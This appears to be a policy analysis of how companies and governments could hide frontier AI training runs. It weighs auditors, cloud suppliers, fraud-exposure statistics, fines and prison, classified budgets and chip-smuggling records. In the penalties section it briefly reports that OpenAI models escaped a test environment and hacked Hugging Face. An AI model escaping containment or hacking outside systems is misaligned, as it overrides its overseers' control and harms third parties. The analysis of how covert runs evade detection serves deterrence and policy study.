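Financial auditors check whether a company's accounts give a fair picture of its finances. They match large payments to contracts and invoices, ask banks and suppliers to confirm balances, and inspect expensive equipment in person. They cannot check everything, so they concentrate on material errors, which are those large or serious enough to matter to a reasonable investor. As a rule of thumb, auditors often set the threshold at 5% of pre-tax profit, or at 0.5–1% of revenue if the company makes little or no profit.

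Anthropic has little profit to measure a secret run against. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its revenue for the year to September was about $35 billion, and 1% of that is $350 million. A secret run of $1 billion would be nearly three times as large, so if Anthropic disguised the spending, its auditors would probably examine the payments.

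Growth is raising this threshold quickly. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, up 47% from the second quarter. That is an annual rate of $68 billion, and one more quarter of such growth would bring it to about $100 billion. A $1 billion training run would then be 1% of revenue. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is already well past this point. It made about $120 billion before tax in 2024, and 5% of that is $6 billion.

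These thresholds give a rough value for B, the budget a company can hide by disguising its spending. The highest premium it could pay for a $1 billion run is B/C − 1.

| Company | Basis for the threshold | B, $ billion | Highest premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, year to September 2026 | 1% of $35 billion revenue | 0.35 | −0.65 |
| Anthropic, third quarter at an annual rate | 1% of $68 billion revenue | 0.68 | −0.32 |
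| Invented company | 1% of $100 billion revenue | 1 | 0 |
| Alphabet, 2024 | 5% of $120 billion pre-tax profit | 6 | 5 |

A negative figure means the company could not disguise the run even at the open price. The true limits are probably lower, because auditors use a smaller working threshold to allow for errors that add up. The SEC warned in a 1999 staff bulletin that percentages are only a starting point, and that a small misstatement can be material if it conceals an unlawful transaction.

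But a company may not need to disguise the spending. If it rents chips, uses them for a secret run and records the cost as research compute, the accounts are correct because the payment matches a real contract and a real service. Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity it has ordered is ready, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). A $1 billion run would cost about as much as ten days of these payments. Auditors would check the capacity and the price, but would have little reason to ask which model the chips had trained.

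Auditors of listed American companies must act on illegal conduct they come across. Under Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, they must tell management and the board's audit committee, and the matter can go to the SEC if the company does nothing about a serious breach. But they search mainly for breaches that directly change the accounts, such as unpaid taxes, and failure to declare a training run does not directly change them.

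### Cloud and chip suppliers

A cloud company knows more about a training run than an auditor does. It knows how many chips a customer uses, how they are connected, how much power they draw and for how long. Heim, Fist and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that cloud companies could use this kind of information to recognise large training runs without reading the customer's data. They would still find it hard to tell a secret run from an ordinary one, because large developers train models all the time and a cloud company does not normally know which runs a customer has declared.

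An unusual order might make a supplier curious, but a developer that already has enough capacity does not need to place one. Mowshowitz quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic has agreed to pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion "regardless of actual usage". A secret run on that capacity would therefore not increase what Anthropic owes them.

Suppliers also have mixed motives. Cloud companies' standard terms forbid illegal use and let them suspend customers, but few would want to lose a customer that owes them $100 billion. Some suppliers are also shareholders, who would lose money in a scandal. The Tech Portal reports that Amazon and Google each hold stakes in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, and that AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the listing. But Google and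 SpaceXAI also sell models that compete with Anthropic's, so they might gain if a scandal damaged it. It is hard to say which of these motives would be stronger.

A company that owns its data centres, as Google and Meta do, can train a model without a cloud supplier knowing. It still has to buy chips, and the manufacturers know how many they have sold it. Outsiders can also see the buildings. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) had used mostly satellite images and permits to cover 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Such monitoring makes a large new site difficult to hide but gives almost no information about the work inside.

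### Customer contracts

Business customers rarely see how a developer trains its models. Their contracts may let them audit the developer, but these audits usually cover the service they buy and how it handles their data. Contracts often also include a warranty that the developer complies with the law, and let the customer cancel if it does not. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, advises businesses to review their contracts with AI developers in light of the new safety and reporting laws.

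These clauses would do little to expose a run, so they mainly affect the exposure loss, L. More than 1,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $1 million in the year to September 2026. If another source revealed an illegal run, many of them could have grounds to cancel at the same time. It is less clear whether they would, because switching may be expensive for a customer that has built its products on one model.

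### Safety audits

A safety audit is separate from a financial audit. It examines whether a developer follows its own safety rules and the law, and it may cover training directly. Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, requires annual independent compliance audits from 2028, unless Congress overrides it first. In November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that California too would need to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

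At the federal level there is only a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company that allowed a secret run could sign such an accord and then limit what the auditor saw. Anthropic has also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. They might notice a secret run just as employees might, and their careers would depend less on the company.

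An auditor could look for a hidden run by comparing a company's total computing capacity for the year with its recorded work. A company with 500,000 H100-equivalents has about 4.4 billion chip-hours a year. On Denain and Wu's assumptions, a run of 10^26 operations takes 2–4% of that, and a run the size of Grok 4 takes 9–22%. An auditor with good records might notice a gap of 20% but could easily miss one of 2%, because some chips are always idle or broken. A compliance audit may not include this comparison if it starts from the models and procedures that the company presents.

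### Wirecard and Theranos

Wirecard, a publicly traded German payments company, deceived its auditors for years. The accounting firm EY approved its accounts for about a decade. In June 2020, EY refused to sign the 2019 accounts because it could find no trace of €1.9 billion that Wirecard claimed to hold through banks in the Philippines, and the company collapsed within days. The *Financial Times* reported that, for more than three years, EY had not directly asked a Singapore bank about money that Wirecard said it had there. The newspaper had published doubts about Wirecard since 2015, and a company lawyer later gave its reporters documents. Germany's financial regulator responded in 2019 by temporarily banning investors from betting against Wirecard's shares and filing a criminal complaint against two of the reporters.

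Theranos, an American blood-testing company, never listed its shares. According to the SEC, it raised more than $700 million with false claims about its technology and finances. It told investors to expect more than $100 million of revenue in 2014 but took in little more than $100,000. Some of the largest investors put in money without seeing audited accounts. Walgreens, the pharmacy chain that offered the tests, hired a laboratory expert, who became suspicious when Theranos refused to show him its laboratory. John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed the company in 2015, writes in *Bad Blood* (2018) that Walgreens went ahead partly because it feared losing the deal to a competitor. Investors and customers who fear missing out on AI could also go ahead despite warning signs.

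Wirecard and Theranos both claimed to have something that did not exist, and anyone who insisted on seeing it could have exposed them. A company with a secret training run is hiding something real, so an outsider would need a reason to suspect the run before asking about it. Due diligence is therefore likely to work less well against secret training than against such frauds, unless the company also invents payments or assets to hide its spending.

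### Who exposes corporate fraud

Famous cases don't show how often auditors and investors uncover fraud. To measure this, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004. They kept those against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, then removed dismissed cases, settlements below $3 million and other unsuitable cases. That left 216 alleged frauds. For each one, they searched some 800 news articles to find out who first brought it to light. At Enron, for example, they credited the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive the press called the whistleblower.

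Companies' own management or boards revealed 64 of the frauds, and others revealed 152, according to Business Ethics (2010). The shares below appear to describe only the 152, because they add up to 100% without the 64.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 15% |
| Financial analysts | 14% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
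| News media | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Customers or competitors | 5% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

Lenders exposed none of the frauds. Auditors had little to gain from exposing one, since Dyck and colleagues found that an auditor who did so was more likely to lose the client. Stricter rules seem to have helped. After a new standard in October 2002 gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud, their share of the exposed frauds rose from 6% to 24%, although the Enron and WorldCom scandals had also made everyone more alert.

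Dyck and colleagues later estimated that only about a third of frauds come to light. They based this estimate on the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed American companies. These companies all had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors watched them closely.

Let F be the share of companies that had already committed fraud, d the normal chance that a fraud is exposed, and d′ the higher chance for Andersen's former clients. If F was the same in both groups, the share of companies with an exposed fraud was Fd among ordinary companies and Fd′ among Andersen's former clients. The first share divided by the second is d/d′. Since d′ is at most 1, d is at most this ratio.

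The ratio ranged from 0.29 to 0.52, depending on the measure of fraud. The economists' best estimate is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45. Earlier studies did not find that Andersen's clients were less honest to begin with. If the clients had been less honest, detection would look rarer than it is.

Some of these cases resemble secret training quite closely. In 35% of the 2010 sample, the company had not told investors about some other breach of the law. Sotheby's, for instance, kept its accounts correctly but did not disclose that it was fixing prices with Christie's.

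### The effect on exposure and the hideable budget

These results give a rough estimate of how much outsiders add to p, the exposure probability. Auditors, shareholders, and customers or competitors exposed 18% of the 152 cases, or about 13% of all 216. If only a third of frauds are ever exposed, these groups together have about a 4% chance of exposing any particular fraud. Including analysts and short sellers, who have much more information once a company lists its shares, raises this to about 11%. The estimate does not count cloud suppliers separately, though they might notice more than an ordinary company's suppliers. It also includes frauds exposed only after several years, when a secret training run might already have served its purpose.

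For the invented company in the earlier example, m* is 7 − 30p, so an exposure probability of 4% lowers it from 7 to 5.8, and a probability of 11% lowers it from 7 to 3.7. If nothing else could expose the run, the company would still be willing to pay several times the open price.

A stock-market listing may matter more for what the company stands to lose. Dyck and colleagues use an earlier estimate that companies lose 25% of their equity value when a fraud is exposed. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at its offer price, so a similar fall would cost its shareholders $275 billion. If the invented company's L were $275 billion and its other numbers stayed the same, secrecy would stop being worthwhile at an exposure probability of about 2.5%. But investors might forgive an undeclared training run more easily than false profits, and a better model would probably be worth more than $10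 billion to a company that size.

The hideable budget, B, depends mainly on whether the company needs new equipment. Due diligence hardly limits B for a run on existing capacity, because the cost is already in the accounts as research. For a hidden site, the company would have to disguise $3 billion to $5 billion of hardware, roughly nine to fourteen times the threshold based on Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026. That amount is below Alphabet's $6 billion threshold, but Alphabet's auditors would still expect to see the hardware.

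## Penalties for companies and their executives

When a secret training run is discovered, the law determines part of the exposure loss, L. AI laws mainly impose fines, some of them very small. People can go to prison under older laws against lying to the government, deceiving investors and exporting controlled goods, but these laws punish what a company does to hide a run, not the training itself.

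### Fines under AI law

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), California's SB 53 imposes civil penalties on a company that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a statement the Act forbids, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its own safety framework. The maximum is $1 million per violation. PolicyRisk notes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, which would not help an executive who knew about the secret training run.

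A company that hid a training run from California for a year might send the state four incomplete summaries and publish one false statement about its framework. If a court counted these as five violations, the company would owe at most $5 million. A smaller developer would owe nothing, because only large developers face the penalty.

The European Union's fines are much larger. Article 101 of the AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must show that the provider broke the Act intentionally or negligently. Under Article 93, it can also order a provider to withdraw a model from the European market, which could cost the company more than the fine.

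The table compares these penalties with the cost of a $1 billion run. The last two columns apply to the hypothetical company from the earlier example, for which a secret run is worth $10 billion (V) if undiscovered and the lawful alternative is worth $2 billion (W). Both columns assume that, if discovered, the company loses the model and incurs the penalty but has no other losses.

| Penalty | L, $ billion | Share of the run's cost | m* at p = 0.5 | Exposure probability at which hiding stops paying, if secrecy is free |
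|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SB 53 violation | 0.001 | 0.1% | 2.0 | 70% |
| Largest EU fine, turnover of $35 billion | 1.05 | 105% | 1.5 | 63% |
| Largest EU fine, turnover of $100 billion | 3 | 300% | 0.5 | 54% |

Even if the hypothetical company had a turnover of $100 billion, nearly three times Anthropic's revenue of about $35 billion for the year to September 2026, the largest EU fine would be $3 billion, which would not stop it from hiding the run. With a 50% chance of exposure, it would still pay a 50% premium for secrecy (m* = 0.5), and the fine would have to reach $4 billion to bring m* down to zero. If the company could pay the $3 billion fine and keep the model, its m* would be 5.5.

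The actual maximum fine may be lower for a fast-growing company because the Commission calculates it from the previous financial year's turnover. A company whose revenue had tripled in a year to $35 billion would face a maximum of about $350 million.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

State governments can also sue under general laws. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 did not cover the attack, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI anyway, alleging that it had created a public nuisance and engaged in unfair or fraudulent business practices (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

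Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An order to give up profits has no fixed limit, so it could take back much of what a company gained from a secret training run. California's unfair competition law also allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts have sometimes counted each person who received a misleading statement as a separate violation. Under that approach, a misleading statement sent to a million customers could bring penalties of up to $2.5 billion.

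The case concerns unsafe testing and has not yet produced a ruling. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The state also alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. A developer that published a safety framework and secretly trained a model outside it could face the same accusation.

### Crimes committed to keep a run secret

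Four kinds of federal crime matter most to executives in the United States.

| Crime | Longest prison sentence | What prosecutors must prove |
|---|---|---|
| False statement to the federal government (18 U.S.C. § 1001) | 5 years, in most cases | The person knowingly and wilfully lied about something important in a federal matter, or concealed a fact they had a duty to disclose |
| Securities fraud (18 U.S.C. § 1348) | 25 years | The person knowingly took part in a scheme to defraud someone in connection with a listed company's securities |
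| False certification of accounts (Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 906) | 10 years, or 20 if wilful | The chief executive or finance chief certified a financial report knowing that it did not meet the requirements |
| Export-control violation (Export Control Reform Act) | 20 years | The person wilfully broke the export rules, for example by shipping controlled chips without a licence |

A company that says nothing about a training run may commit none of these crimes. No federal law requires it to declare the run, so silence is not concealment under the first statute. A false report sent only to California would normally fall outside that statute too, because it covers only federal matters. But an executive who lied to a federal official asking about the run could go to prison.

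Securities fraud requires a material deception. Hiding a $1 billion training run could be material because the run is illegal, even at a company with more than $100 billion in cash. The general ban on securities fraud also covers private companies' shares and carries a sentence of up to 20 years in prison.

False certification would be harder to prove if the company had correctly recorded the run as research compute. The company would violate the export rules only if it sent controlled chips or technology abroad without permission.

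A careful company could therefore train a model secretly in the United States, on chips it already owned, and risk little more than SB 53's fines. The criminal risk grows when investors, auditors or officials ask questions, because executives must then reveal the run or lie about it. A legal duty to answer such questions could deter executives more than a larger fine for failing to report.

### Penalties under the proposed treaty

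Article IV of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require each government to prohibit training runs above the limit by anyone in its jurisdiction, and to stop and report any it discovers. The article does not specify how governments should punish the people responsible.

The draft says more about banned research, for which Article IX requires governments to create penalties that fit the seriousness of the violation and are strong enough to deter it, changing their laws if necessary. Scher and colleagues think the penalties may need to be severe, and cite as a precedent the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which provided for fines and imprisonment for unauthorised disclosure of nuclear secrets. They also suggest that governments explore extending crimes against humanity to cover researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence (AI capable of destroying humanity) "at the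 expense of the people of Earth".

Article II adds a presumption that unauthorised development above the limits is aimed at building superintelligence. If a country copied this into its criminal law, prosecutors would have to prove that an executive approved a training run, but not what the executive hoped to achieve. Courts in many countries would probably object to presuming intent in this way. Even without the presumption, an executive who never lied to anyone could go to prison for approving such a run.

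### Volkswagen's emissions deception

Volkswagen is a useful comparison because it was a large, profitable company that deceived regulators about a real product. From 2008 to 2015 it sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during those tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

The deception lasted about seven years. It was exposed after the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of diesel cars on the road. In 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen model emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. It admitted the cheating in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its cars for the following year.

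Outsiders found Volkswagen's fraud by testing its cars, which anyone could buy or rent. They could not test a hidden model that never leaves a company's servers.

Volkswagen puts the cost of the scandal so far at about €33 billion (about $37 billion at the May 2025 exchange rate), according to cash.ch's *Gericht kippt Volkswagens Deal mit früherem Audi-Chef*. If exposure cost the invented company that much, it would stop hiding its run once the chance of exposure passed 15%, even if secrecy cost nothing. But much of Volkswagen's money went on buying back or repairing cars and compensating their owners. A secret training run has no similar group of customers with a faulty product, so $37 billion is probably too high an estimate of the loss unless the model also causes harm.

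In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. American courts sentenced an engineer, James Liang, to 40 months in prison and a manager, Oliver Schmidt, to seven years. In Germany, a court in Braunschweig convicted four more people of fraud in May 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025) reports that the court gave four and a half years in prison to Jens Hadler, who had led the development of diesel engines, and two years and seven months to Hanno Jelden, another senior engineer. The other two, one of them a former member of the Volkswagen brand's development board, received suspended sentences.

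More senior people fared better. Rupert Stadler, the former head of Volkswagen's Audi brand, received a suspended sentence for fraud in 2023, and his conviction became final in December 2025. No court has convicted Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's chief executive at the time. American prosecutors charged him in 2018, but Germany does not extradite its citizens to the United States. German prosecutors told a court that he knew about the software by May 2014, which he denies. His poor health has repeatedly delayed the German case (Connor, 2025, *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal*).

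If secret training followed the same pattern, the engineers would have more reason to fear prison than the chief executive who ordered the run, and so more reason to report it or to cooperate with prosecutors, as Liang did.

By contrast, a judge sentenced Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of Theranos, to more than 11 years in prison in 2022 for defrauding investors. She ran a much smaller company than Volkswagen and had spoken to investors herself, so she could not plausibly blame her engineers. The head of a frontier AI company is probably in a position more like hers than Winterkorn's at Volkswagen, because that person would normally have to approve a billion-dollar training run and often raises the money for it.

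### Prosecutions for chip smuggling

American prosecutors are willing to pursue individuals over AI hardware. In March 2026 they charged three people connected with Super Micro, an American server maker, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of AI technology to China without the required licences. One of them, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, has pleaded guilty to four counts, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The indictment also alleges that he lied to a Commerce Department officer during an inspection.

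The export-control charge alone carries up to 20 years in prison. The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* reports that Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro and a board member when he was charged, has not pleaded guilty and the third defendant is a fugitive. A judge will sentence Sun in September 2027, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*.

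Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro itself. The company said in August 2026 that an independent review found that its current senior managers had not known about the scheme. A large company can apparently avoid prosecution in such cases if it can blame a few people and dismiss them. This would be harder if its chief executive had ordered the crime.

Smaller companies and their owners have less protection. In October 2025 Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, according to the US Department of Justice. FOX 4's *Feds say Houston-linked ‘Operation Gatekeeper’ broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline* reported that he faced up to ten years in prison and his company a fine of up to twice its gross gain. Covering Katy News reported that he agreed to cooperate in the hope of a shorter sentence. In October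 2026 prosecutors charged another company owner, Greg Lui, in a case involving $300 million worth of servers. He could face more than 20 years in prison if convicted on all counts, according to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*.

All these cases concern where the chips went, and nobody faced charges for what the buyers trained on them. The cases would be a warning to a company planning a hidden site abroad, but much less of one to a company using lawfully bought chips at home.

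### Limited liability and insurance

A company cannot pay more than it has, and limited liability normally protects its shareholders from paying the rest. The economist Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) shows that a person or company that could cause more damage than it can pay for takes too little care, because it ignores the part it will never have to pay. It also has less reason to buy liability insurance, because the insurance would mostly cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

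Suppose the invented company's whole exposure loss of $20 billion is legal liability, and it carries out the run through a subsidiary with only $2 billion in assets. If it can abandon the subsidiary, its loss falls to $2 billion and m* rises from −8 to 1. Courts can make a parent company pay if it used a subsidiary to commit fraud, but they rarely do.

Anthropic has enough cash to pay any likely fine. Shavell's judgment-proof problem, that companies have too little incentive to prevent harm they can't fully pay for, matters more for small developers and for damage too large for any company to cover. If a secretly trained model caused a disaster costing $1 trillion, the owners of even a very rich company would bear only part of the loss.

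Executives can pass on much of their personal liability too. Companies buy insurance that covers their directors' legal costs and settlements. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, lets a company reimburse an executive's criminal fine if the executive acted in good faith and had no reasonable cause to think the conduct unlawful. An executive who knowingly approved an illegal training run should fail this test, and insurance policies usually exclude deliberate fraud. But the exclusion often applies only after a final court ruling, and many cases settle before then.

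Volkswagen's managers paid very little of the scandal's cost. In 2021 the company agreed to a settlement of about €288 million with former executives and their insurers, less than 1% of the €33 billion total. Winterkorn was to pay €11.2 million. Stadler was to pay €4.1 million, although about €300 million of damage was attributed to him in the case. Volkswagen said Stadler could not afford more. In October 2026 a German court overturned the shareholders' approval of Stadler's deal because they had received too little information about his wealth. The ruling is not yet final, according to dpa-AFX's *Gericht kippt Volkswagens Deal mit früherem Audi-Chef*.

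### Certainty, severity and prison

In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review of research on punishment, the criminologist Daniel Nagin found that the certainty of being caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment, and that little evidence supports making already long prison sentences longer. If this holds for AI companies, a regulator with good inspectors and modest fines would prevent more secret training than one with huge fines and no inspectors.

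Most of the studies Nagin reviewed concern ordinary crimes such as theft and drunk driving. An executive who plans a training run for months, with lawyers to consult, may consider the size of the penalty more carefully than a thief does. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a review of research on corporate crime, found little evidence that punishment alone deters companies. Combining measures such as regular inspections, penalties and advice seemed to work better, though many of the underlying studies were weak.

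Prison differs from a fine because an executive cannot insure against it or pass it on to shareholders. Suppose the chief executive of the invented company owns 2% of it, the chance of exposure is 50%, and the only corporate penalty is a $3 billion EU fine. If secrecy costs nothing extra, hiding the run is worth $0.5 billion more to the company, on average, than obeying the law, and the chief executive's share is $10 million. If one exposed run in ten leads to prison, the chief executive has a 5% chance of going to prison, and hiding the run is not worthwhile for anyone who would pay more than $200 million to avoid it. Many founders of AI companies could afford that much, and some would presumably pay it.

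The likelihood of prison also matters. If only one exposed run in 50 led to prison, the figure would rise to $1 billion. The threat of prison is probably the strongest legal deterrent to secret training by a company, but at present executives face it only if they tell a lie that prosecutors can prove.

### Heads of government

A head of government who orders a secret training run faces much less personal risk than a company executive who does the same. The order may be lawful at home, since a government can often authorise its own secret programmes. A treaty normally binds the state rather than its leader. In an authoritarian country, the leader may also control the prosecutors and judges.

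Leaders of democracies also have some legal protection. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that former presidents have absolute immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers, and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. Foreign courts can rarely prosecute serving heads of state and government, because international law gives them immunity.

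The Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s shows how this can work for a secret programme. American officials sold weapons to Iran and used some of the money to fund rebels in Nicaragua, although Congress had restricted such aid. An independent prosecutor charged 14 people, mostly with lying about the operation or covering it up, and 11 pleaded guilty or were convicted by juries. Appeal courts overturned two of the convictions, and President George H. W. Bush pardoned six people, some before trial. The prosecutor never charged President Ronald Reagan.

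The International Criminal Court can try heads of government, but only for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Secret training is none of these unless governments adopt an extension like the one Scher and colleagues suggest. Neither the United States nor China belongs to the court. The court issued a warrant for Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, in 2023, and he has remained in office. Leaders are more vulnerable once they lose power. Rodrigo Duterte, a former president of the Philippines, was in The Hague to face charges of crimes against humanity in March 2025, less than three years after leaving office.

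## Money, power, chips and sites that a state can supply itself

A government that trains a model in secret does not need investors or customers. It can pay with tax money, build on military land, draw electricity from a grid it owns or regulates, and assign its own staff. Chips are harder to get, because only a few companies can make the best ones, and a state that hides its chips will usually have far fewer of them than its rivals. Much of what a state loses through secrecy is therefore computing power and time, which do not appear in any budget.

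### Classified budgets

The United States publishes how much it spends on intelligence each year but very little about what it buys. For the 2024 fiscal year, Congress gave national intelligence programmes $76.5 billion and military ones $29.8 billion, a total of $106.3 billion. China publishes only an official defence budget, about $246 billion in 2025, and many foreign analysts think the real figure is higher. Britain's main intelligence agencies share roughly £4 billion (about $5 billion) a year.

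The table compares these budgets with the cost of a cluster of 100,000 AI chips, which is $3 billion to $5 billion. The last column uses the same price per chip.

| Annual budget | $ billion | Share needed for 100,000 chips | Share needed for 500,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence, 2024 | 106 | 3–5% | 14–24% |
| China's official defence budget, 2025 | 246 | 1–2% | 6–10% |
| British intelligence agencies | about 5 | 60–100% | 300–500% |

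Most of the American money already goes to salaries, satellites and other long-running programmes. The NSA's share was $10.8 billion, according to documents that Edward Snowden leaked to *The Washington Post* in 2013. An agency with that budget could not find $3 billion without cutting something large, so it would probably need new money, and some members of Congress would have to know. Very few might be told, because the law lets the Pentagon brief only a handful of committee leaders on its most sensitive programmes.

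Suppose the United States could divert 5% of its intelligence budget for a year without raising questions. Its hideable budget, B, would be $5.3 billion, which allows a premium of up to 4.3 on a $1 billion run. A company with Anthropic's revenue could not hide even the open price of such a run from its auditors.

### Land, electricity and staff

The NSA's data centre in Utah shows how much of a large computing site a state can supply. The agency built it on a National Guard training ground for about $1.5 billion, with 65 megawatts of power. Today's clusters use 1.3 to 1.8 kilowatts per chip, so 65 megawatts would run about 36,000 to 50,000 H100s. The site's location is public, but its workload is secret. A government with a site like this may therefore not need to hide a building unless foreign inspectors have a right to enter.

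Even so, the Utah site left records with the local government. The city of Bluffdale supplied its cooling water and at first refused to say how much, but a state committee ordered the city to release the figures to *The Salt Lake Tribune*.

A Chinese newspaper would be unlikely to force such a disclosure. State-owned companies also run nearly all of China's transmission network. A 150-megawatt cluster running all year would use 1.3 terawatt-hours, or about 0.013% of the roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity the country generated in 2024.

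The Chinese state also has so many data centres that one more would not stand out. In 2022 it launched Eastern Data Western Compute, a national project to process data in rural western regions with plentiful renewable energy. The plan includes eight hubs and ten large clusters (Hanso, 2025, *More Than Meets the AI*). More than 30 Chinese cities are developing AI computing centres, according to Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers*, and the central government has endorsed building somewhat ahead of demand. If some of that capacity is idle, the state could use it for secret work without building anything new.

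Outsiders have looked for military purposes behind this construction and found little evidence. Strider, an intelligence company, found that 88 of 856 organisations involved had at least one tie to the Chinese military, the defence industry or a body under American sanctions. It takes this as a sign that the data centres had military aims from the beginning, but ties among about a tenth of the organisations are weak support for that conclusion. Webster, in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, speculates that a military complex near Beijing could house a secret AI project, but concedes that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there.

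States can direct people as well. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of whom did not know what they were making. The Soviet Union put its weapons scientists in closed cities that they needed permission to leave. In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States.

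The US government has less power over researchers. It cannot order them to work for it in peacetime, and it would struggle to outbid their employers because ordinary federal salaries are capped at about $200,000, so it would probably have to hire a company.

### Chip makers and their records

No state can yet make frontier AI chips in secret. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Three companies make the memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that a covert factory for frontier chips is infeasible today and will probably remain so in the coming years, because it would have to be so large and complex.

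China is trying to build its own chip supply. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine. It had not yet produced working chips, which the government wanted by 2028. The United States has again allowed some chip sales to China. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) states that access to Nvidia's H200 chips eases China's shortage of compute for training frontier models in the short term, but does not appear to have changed its plans to replace American chips.

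Lawful chip sales leave records. *How to Catch a GPU* cites data in which analysts traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. They attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Further work could probably trace many of these too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, which could reach it only if one owner held all of those chips.

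Even tiny chip purchases can be traced. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records, trade data and company data to study how restricted Nvidia chips reach China. It found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 of the chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry.

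Plans for much larger purchases have also become public. Bloomberg found that local authorities in Xinjiang and Qinghai had authorised data centres for more than 115,000 Nvidia chips that American rules barred from China, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. The authorisations do not prove that anyone delivered the chips.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China uses 45,000 H100-equivalents for government surveillance, military-related and industrial purposes combined. It rates this figure as the least certain in its estimate, because military use of AI leaves almost no public trace.

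### Smuggling into China

The best evidence on how many chips can go unrecorded comes from smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's computing capacity and 3% of the world's. That many would fill six or seven clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents each.

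Epoch AI blended two estimates. For one, it collected indictments and press investigations about chips that had left the lawful supply chain. These covered about 282,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 90% of them from two cases, Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Epoch reduced the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then scaled the result up, assuming that authorities and journalists had detected about a quarter of all diversion, a rate it chose partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The median estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

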